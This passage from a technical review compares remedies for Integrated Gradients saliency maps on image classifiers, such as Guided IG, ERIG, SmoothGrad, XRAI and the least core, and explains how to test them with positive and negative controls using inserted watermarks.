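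Guided IG does worse than plain IG in every column, the reverse of Murphy and Shrestha's result. On all six ImageNet networks in the study, it did worse than IG on deletion and overlap. On insertion, it did better on two and worse on four. The two papers used different networks and scoring rules. Thresholding also penalises maps with a few very bright pixels, which may account for some of the low overlap scores for Guided IG and IDGI. Guided IG can still improve on IG in some settings, but the 2021 results are no longer enough reason to assume it will.

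Myana and colleagues tested a variant of ERIG that restores the sign of each pixel's gradient, so that contributions with opposite signs can cancel along the path. On ResNet101, the variant raised overlap with the object from 0.162 to 0.251 but lowered the insertion score from 0.489 to 0.311, so whether it improves on ERIG depends on the score used.

ERIG was also tested with twelve baselines on two networks. Single-colour baselines generally gave similar localisation and insertion scores, as expected, since ERIG doesn't multiply by the difference between the image and the baseline. A blurred baseline lowered the overlap slightly on ResNet101, from 0.162 to 0.154, and more on the transformer EVA-02, from 0.132 to 0.097. Plain IG, which does multiply by that difference, would probably be more sensitive to the choice of baseline.

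### Costs and evidence compared

Myana and colleagues measured the running times for Guided IG, Blur IG, IDGI and ERIG per step on ResNet101. Guided IG is slow because it must compute the gradients at one image before it can construct the next, so a graphics processor can't process all the images on the path in parallel.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Cost compared with IG | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
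| Black and white baselines | Colour | 2 times | Localisation |
| Random baselines | Colour | One run per baseline | Localisation |
| Blurred baseline | Colour | One extra blur | Localisation and insertion, with ERIG only |
| Expected gradients | Colour | About the same, or more for extra samples | Localisation, insertion and deletion; examples with natural distractors |
| Guided IG | Steep gradients where the score is flat | About 20 times | Localisation, insertion and deletion; ignored bird parts |
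| Blur IG | Colour and the dimmed images on the path | About 6 times | Localisation, insertion and deletion; ignored bird parts |
| IDGI | Steep gradients where the score is flat; colour | About 1.2 times | Localisation, insertion and deletion; ignored bird parts |
| IG² | Colour and steep gradients | 10 to 20 times | Localisation, insertion and deletion; natural distractors |
| Reveal-IG | Oddities at single images on the path | About 7 times | Localisation, insertion, deletion and random removal |
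| ERIG | Steep, unstable gradients; colour | About 1.25 times | Localisation, insertion, deletion and stability; ignored bird parts |

None of this evidence comes from photographs with an injected mark. The closest substitute is a test that Myana and colleagues ran on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds assembled from separate parts. It checks the network's response as well as the map. For each picture, the test identifies the parts whose removal changes the target logit by less than 5 percent. The score is 1 minus the fraction of those parts that the map still marks as important.

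| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.810 | 0.970 | 0.900 |
| Guided IG | 0.799 | 0.840 | 0.841 |
| Blur IG | 0.699 | 0.723 | 0.735 |
| IDGI | 0.788 | 0.949 | 0.871 |
| ERIG | 0.872 | 0.978 | 0.924 |

Only ERIG improved on plain IG. Guided IG, Blur IG and IDGI marked more of the ignored parts as important than plain IG did on all three networks, although they scored better in some of the other tests. These parts belong to the bird, and the test removes them one at a time. If two parts provide the same evidence, removing either alone hardly changes the logit, so both count as ignored. Some of the apparent errors may be attribution shared between redundant parts.

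## Other remedies, and testing whether a remedy works

Even with a different baseline or path, the map still comes from one network's gradients and has one value per pixel. Other remedies average the map over noisy copies of the photograph, add up attributions by region, adjust the weights used to compute the gradients, retrain the network, or assign credit by a different rule. Each addresses only some causes of a shift, and researchers have rarely tried any of them on images with an inserted mark.

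### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. In 2020, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, gave it as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla F(x+n_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of copies and $n_j$ is the noise added to copy $j$. IG maps can take the place of the gradients.

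Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input helps when the score's slope changes sharply. The score $a + 0.1\sin(100(a-d))$ has gradients of 11 and −10 when $a$ and $d$ are both 1, although changing $d$ can never change the score by more than 0.2. If the noise on each input has a standard deviation of 0.01 (about 2.5 levels on a scale of 0 to 255), the average gradients are 4.7 and −3.7. With a standard deviation of 0.05, they are almost exactly 1 and 0. The noise has to be about as wide as the ripples in the score, and for a real network nobody knows that width beforehand.

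Averaging over noisy copies does not remove effects that are the same in every copy. In the linear four-input example, the distractor's pixels have gradients of +0.5 and −0.5 however much noise is added. If the score is $\min(1, a+d)$, averaging IG maps still gives the mark half the credit. Averaging plain gradients gives both inputs zero if the noise is small, which is the saturation problem IG was designed to solve.

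Schwarzenberg and Castle included noise-averaged IG in a deletion test on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, in which they replaced the highest-ranked patches with average colours. The network's confidence fell faster when the patches were ranked by noise-averaged IG than when they were ranked by plain IG.

### Adding up attributions by region

Pixels with large attributions of opposite sign can make a mark glow even if it has no net effect. Summing over regions removes that glow. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, do this in four steps:

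1. Divide the photograph into regions of similar colour, six times over from fine to coarse, and widen each region by 5 pixels so that it includes its edges.
2. Compute IG with a black and a white baseline.
3. Add up the signed attributions in each region and divide by the region's area.
4. Select the region with the highest result, then repeat with the remaining regions until the selection covers the whole picture.

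They tested the idea behind this on two-pixel functions that peak at one point. Changing either pixel could lower the score from 1 to below 0.5, yet IG sometimes gave one of them an attribution of zero. The two attributions always added up to 1, so their sum was reliable even when the individual attributions weren't. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the dog's pixels had both positive and negative attributions for "cat", but their sum was negative.

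In the four-input example, the distractor's attributions of +0.5 and −0.5 sum to zero, so a region that contains both pixels gets a score of zero. But if the colour segmentation puts them in separate regions, as could easily happen with a two-colour logo, the region with +0.5 ranks first, above the object.

XRAI doesn't help when attribution is split between the mark and the object, and dividing by area can make the problem worse. Suppose a dog covering 10,000 pixels and a sticker covering 784 each get an attribution of 0.5. The sticker then has about 13 times as much attribution per pixel, so XRAI ranks it first. The ranking also doesn't distinguish a region that strongly lowers the score from one that has no effect, because both end up near the bottom.

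### Correcting for suppressors

Pattern-guided IG, the method that Schwarzenberg and Castle proposed, is aimed at suppressors, the inputs that a network uses only to cancel noise. It multiplies each weight by a number called a pattern before computing the gradients. The patterns come from data and measure how each input to a neuron varies with the neuron's output. For a linear model with weights $w$, inputs $x$ and output $y$, the patterns are

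$$p = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}{w^{\top}\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}$$

In the earlier example with weights of 1 and −1 and inputs of 0.6 and 0.1, the second input is pure noise. The model cancels the noise, so this input doesn't vary with the output and its pattern is 0, while the first input's pattern is 1. Pattern-guided IG therefore gives 0.6 and 0, whereas plain IG gives 0.6 and −0.1. The pattern-guided attributions no longer add up to the score of 0.5, so we lose completeness, which is the easiest way to check a before-and-after comparison.

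Pattern-guided IG might separate the confounded watermark networks of Clark and colleagues from the balanced ones, because the watermark was informative about the class only in the confounded set. This is still a guess, since the published tests used a two-input model and the deletion test on ordinary photographs, where the method beat nine others on the network VGG-16. Deletion is a poor test of the method's main purpose, because removing a suppressor also makes a network perform worse. The patterns also contain no information about a sticker that never appeared in the data used to estimate them.

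### Training the network differently

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, from March 2026, changes the network rather than the IG formula. It uses adversarial training, which finds a tiny change to each training image that greatly increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. This makes the output less sensitive to small changes in the image. The paper also adds a smoothing step, which blurs the filter responses after an early layer, mixes them and adds the result to the unblurred responses.

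The results for IG on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, were:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Accuracy on attacked photographs | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| Concentration of the map on few pixels (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
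| Instability relative to change in output (lower is better) | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |
| Pixel-removal score (higher is better) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Thirty points of accuracy is a lot to lose for these gains, though the loss was smaller, about 10 points, on two sets of simpler images. Smoothing made the maps more stable under random noise, most clearly on ImageNette. But when the paper measured instability relative to the change in the output, smoothing removed only part of the instability that adversarial training had added, and the maps were no more stable than those of the ordinary network.

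In the same paper, 65 graduate students also rated maps from the three kinds of network. Their average rating for whether a map sufficiently explained the network's decision rose from 2.08 out of 5 with ordinary training to 3.33 with smoothing. These were plain gradient maps, not IG maps, and the students could not check whether a map was right.

Retraining is an option only for someone who can still choose the network. A cleaner map from the new network doesn't show whether the old one relied on a mark. The new network may also respond to the mark differently, so the removal test has to be repeated. The paper doesn't report a test with inserted marks.

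### The least core

Because IG and the Shapley value average over partial images, they can give positive credit to a region that lowers the score in the complete image. Nagarajan and colleagues propose assigning credit with the least core instead, a rule from game theory which ensures that no group of patches gets much less credit than the score it produces alone.

Let $v(S)$ be the class logit when only the patches in $S$ are visible, minus the logit of the fully covered picture. If $N$ is the set of all patches and $x_i$ is the credit given to patch $i$, the least core solves the linear program

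$$\min_{x,\;\varepsilon \ge 0}\ \varepsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in N} x_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i\in S} x_i \ge v(S)-\varepsilon \ \text{ for every } S\subseteq N$$

The first condition is completeness. The others cap each group's shortfall, the amount by which its credit falls below what it earns alone, at $\varepsilon$. The program finds $\varepsilon^*$, the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which all the conditions can hold together.

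To see why this penalises a harmful distractor $D$, let $C$ be the rest of the picture. The patches in $C$ must get at least $v(C)-\varepsilon^*$, and the total is only $v(N)$, so

$$x(D) \le v(N)-v(C)+\varepsilon^*$$

where $x(D)$ is the distractor's total credit. If adding the distractor to the rest of the picture lowers the logit by 2 and $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.5, its credit is at most −1.5.

The six-player example from "Checking whether the network used the distractor" shows the effect. The four useful players earn 100 without the distractors, the two distractors earn 10 by themselves, and all six earn 50 together. The two groups therefore earn 110 separately, which is 60 more than there is to divide, so the smallest possible limit on each group's shortfall is 30. The useful players get 70 and the distractors get −20, or −10 each if they are treated alike. The distractors' Shapley values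 were +3 each.

The penalty weakens as $\varepsilon^*$ grows. With the score $a + d - 1.5ad$, the object and the mark each score 1 alone and 0.5 together, so $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.75 and the mark gets +0.25, the same as from IG. For $\min(1, a+d)$, the least core also gives each input ½. The least core and the Shapley value agree whenever two players score less together than the sum of their separate scores. The least core can therefore improve on the Shapley value in such cases only if the object or the distractor is split into several patches.

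#### Results on image classifiers

Nagarajan and colleagues compared the two rules on their red-marker pictures and on regions already in ImageNet photographs. The marker figures are averages per patch, and the ImageNet figures are totals per region.

| Region and network | Shapley value | Least core |
|---|---|---|
| Red marker, ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Red marker, ViT-B/16 | 0.419 | −0.221 |
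| Natural distractors, ResNet-50 | 2.338 | 1.262 |
| Natural distractors, ViT-B/16 | 2.177 | 1.645 |
| Random control regions, ResNet-50 | 0.614 | 0.838 |
| Random control regions, ViT-B/16 | 1.810 | 1.959 |

The least core gave distractors less credit than the Shapley value did, but it gave the control regions more, so it doesn't lower the credit of every region. Most of the distractors' credit was still positive. The fire in the stove picture got 0.85 instead of 3.60, although adding it to a context that already scored highly had lowered the stove logit.

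The comparison covers only selected pictures. Like the marker pictures, the natural regions were included only if they raised the logit in weak contexts and lowered it in strong ones, which left 354 regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16. Nagarajan and colleagues caution that the results describe these cases, not ImageNet in general. Because the comparison is with Shapley values, it also doesn't show how much the least core would improve on an IG map.

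Switching from the Shapley value to the Banzhaf value is a simpler change, and it accounts for much of the marker result on ResNet-50. Both values are averages, but the Banzhaf value includes each of the other patches with a probability of one half, so very sparse pictures hardly affect it. It gave the marker 0.076, close to the least core's 0.041. On ViT-B/16 it gave 0.355, so the least core made a much bigger difference there.

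#### Cost and sampling

The linear program has one condition for each group of patches, and a picture divided into 64 patches has $2^{64}$ groups, or about 18 billion billion. Nagarajan and colleagues sampled 6,400 groups, including each patch with probability one half, and added the empty group and the full picture. The network therefore has to run 6,400 times per picture before the program can be solved. IG usually needs a few hundred gradient computations at most and gives a value for every pixel.

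Sampling also undermines the argument for using the least core. The proof that it penalises a distractor depends on the condition for $C$, the picture with only the distractor missing. Such a random sample almost never includes $C$, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the figures in the table. An experimenter could add the condition by hand, but only for a region they already suspect, and computing $v(C)$ for that region is the same as running the removal test.

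Kera and colleagues used artificial games with 10 and 14 players to measure how much accuracy each method loses when it samples only some groups of players. They scored how well each method ranked the distractors below all other players, with 1 as a perfect score. The least-core solution with the smallest sum of squares scored 1.000 with all groups, 0.967 with half and 0.879 with a tenth. With a tenth of the groups, the score for identifying useful players was still 0.983. The image experiments sampled a much smaller fraction of the groups.

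The linear program can also have many solutions. In the six-player game, an ordinary solver gave two identical distractors +5 and −25, and Kera and colleagues recommend a further rule for choosing among the solutions. The nucleolus, which goes on to minimise the second-largest shortfall, then the third and so on, gave both distractors −10 and kept the useful players in the right order. But it is slow to compute. With 16 players, half the runs passed the one-hour limit and the rest took about 36 minutes. A smooth approximation that Kera and colleagues call the entropic least core took about 5 seconds, but it still needs the score of every group.

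### Positive and negative controls

Making a mark fade from the map is not enough to show that a remedy works. A program that blacked out everything outside the dog would remove every sticker from every map, including stickers that the network relies on. Two controls are needed:

- In the negative control, the network ignores the mark, and the map should give it little or no credit.
- In the positive control, the network relies on the mark, and the map should still give it substantial credit.

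Ideally, both controls use the same pictures and marks, so that only the network differs. A remedy improves on IG if it widens the gap between the two results. Lower credit in both controls could mean only that the map has become fainter in that area.

A network trained without watermarks can still respond to one, as Clark and colleagues' networks did, so it isn't automatically a negative control. The experimenter should check how much adding the watermark changes the logit in both complete and partial pictures. Rao and colleagues' disconnected photographs provide a stricter test because the network can't use them at all. Plain IG already gives these photographs zero attribution, so the test can only show whether a remedy introduces a new error, such as spreading credit over pixels the network ignores.

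#### Making sure the network relies on the mark

For the positive control, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images was 97 percent accurate on the backgrounds alone. They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map covering only the background, and IG had the highest similarity of 15 methods, at 0.70.

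Zhou and colleagues object to that ideal. They trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate when shown the animal alone, the background alone, or both. A network that can use the background may still use the animal, so attribution to the animal isn't necessarily wrong.

Their own design avoids the problem by assigning labels at random before adding the marks. It can also produce networks that rely only partly on the mark. Suppose there are two labels, and each image keeps its original label with probability $r$, where $r$ is at least one half, and otherwise gets the other label. A network that uses only the original content can then be right at most a fraction $r$ of the time, so any accuracy reliably above $r$ must come from the mark. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, for a nearly perfect network, the altered area's Shapley share should be at least $1.5 - r$,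 or 80 percent when $r = 0.7$. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, followed the expected trend for watermarks but not for other alterations.

They also point out that a network can use the absence of a mark. If only class A has a watermark, an empty corner is evidence for class B, and a correct map may highlight it. The saliency methods they tested detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. A positive control should therefore include unmarked images and count attribution everywhere a mark could have been.

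Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a saliency method before anyone relies on its maps. The developer trains networks that are guaranteed to use certain features and checks that the method highlights them. This test catches methods that miss features the network uses, but not methods that highlight features it ignores, so the developer also needs a negative control.

#### A comparison with both controls

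Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study comes closest to testing remedies in both ways. The table shows how much more the maps resembled an ideal map of the tag in networks that relied on the tag than in normal networks. A larger number means the maps better separate the two kinds of network. Guided backpropagation changes gradient maps by blocking negative signals as they pass backward through the network.

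| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| IG | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

SmoothGrad separated the networks less well than IG on both kinds of X-ray. On the dog photographs, the difference was too small to mean much. These results are evidence that noise averaging won't solve the problem, although the study averaged plain gradients rather than IG maps.

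Guided backpropagation had the highest similarity to the tag in the networks that relied on the tag, between 0.76 and 0.88, so someone who ran only the positive control would choose it. But it also had the highest similarity in the normal networks, between 0.61 and 0.81, so it gave the strongest false alarms. Its separation was still good. However, a remedy's maps should also change when the network's higher layers are reset to random weights, and the 2020 study had found that guided backpropagation's maps hardly did.

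When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the attribution methods in the 2022 study revealed it reliably. The study recommends using pictures that contain the suspected mark and computing the map for the class associated with that mark. Maps of unmarked pictures did not reliably expose the networks that depended on the tag.

No one has published results from both inserted-mark controls for any of the other remedies in this section. The random regions in the least-core study aren't a negative control in this sense, because Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately chose ones that affected the logit.

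#### What people noticed

A map can contain the right information without helping anyone find a faulty network. In the 2020 study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They looked at photographs, predictions and maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each network. These are the median ratings:

| Map shown | Normal network | Network relying on the background |
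|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| IG | 3 | 3 |

The median rating with IG was the same for both networks, even though IG had matched the ideal background map best in the study's other experiment. Most participants said the maps for the faulty network highlighted something unexpected, but many still didn't clearly reject the network. Participants gave much lower ratings to networks trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

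SmoothGrad looks better than IG here, but it did less well in the larger 2022 study. With SmoothGrad maps, participants gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, and the normal network a median of 4, whether or not they knew which shortcuts to look for. That study did not show participants IG maps, so the evidence on how people read IG is limited to the smaller study.

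### Why localisation and insertion scores can mislead

Most of the evidence for new attribution methods comes from localisation scores, which measure how much a map overlaps the object. Suppose a network gets 80 percent of its dog score from a logo in the corner. An accurate map would put most of its attribution on the logo and get a low localisation score. A map that simply traced the dog would get a nearly perfect score while hiding the network's reliance on the logo.

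A localisation score can also rise without any new information about the network. In tests on ImageNet, Kapishnikov and colleagues reported a score of 0.729 for IG with black and white baselines and 0.836 for XRAI. XRAI starts from the same kind of IG map, then groups pixels into segments along colour edges, a step that doesn't involve the network. Much of the gain probably comes from this grouping, since colour edges often follow the outline of an object.

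Insertion scores seem safer because they test the network's output as the highest-ranked pixels return to the picture. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show that a map can do extremely well on this test for the wrong reason. They used an optimiser to find the sequence of pixels that raised the score fastest, and compared the resulting maps with those from existing methods. These are some of their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

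| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.395 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.849 | 0.207 |

The two tests rank these four methods in opposite orders. IG had the worst insertion score in the whole comparison and the best deletion score, so the choice of test largely determines which method ranks best.

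For each original photograph, Zhang and McMillan then switched off the late-layer filter outputs that supported the prediction, one at a time, until the class probability had halved. They repeated the insertion test with those outputs still off. The maps from existing methods kept 38 to 46 percent of their insertion scores, but the optimised maps kept 82 percent. The optimised sequences evidently raised the class probability through features the network had not relied on for the original photograph. The optimiser could even start from an all-black picture and make the network output a requested class 97 percent of the time.

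They reduced the problem by blocking optimisation steps that moved the network's internal values away from those for the original photograph. In the stricter version, the insertion score fell to 0.590 and the share kept after switching off the supporting outputs fell to 42 percent. Zhang and McMillan caution that their check can rank methods but can't certify that a map is faithful, because every partly restored picture changes the network's internal values somewhat.

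The same weakness can appear with ordinary distractors, without an optimiser. If a small sticker alone produces the full dog score, a map that ranks the sticker first gets a better insertion score than one that ranks the dog first, because the sticker has far fewer pixels to restore. This is true even if removing the sticker from the complete photograph would not change the dog score.
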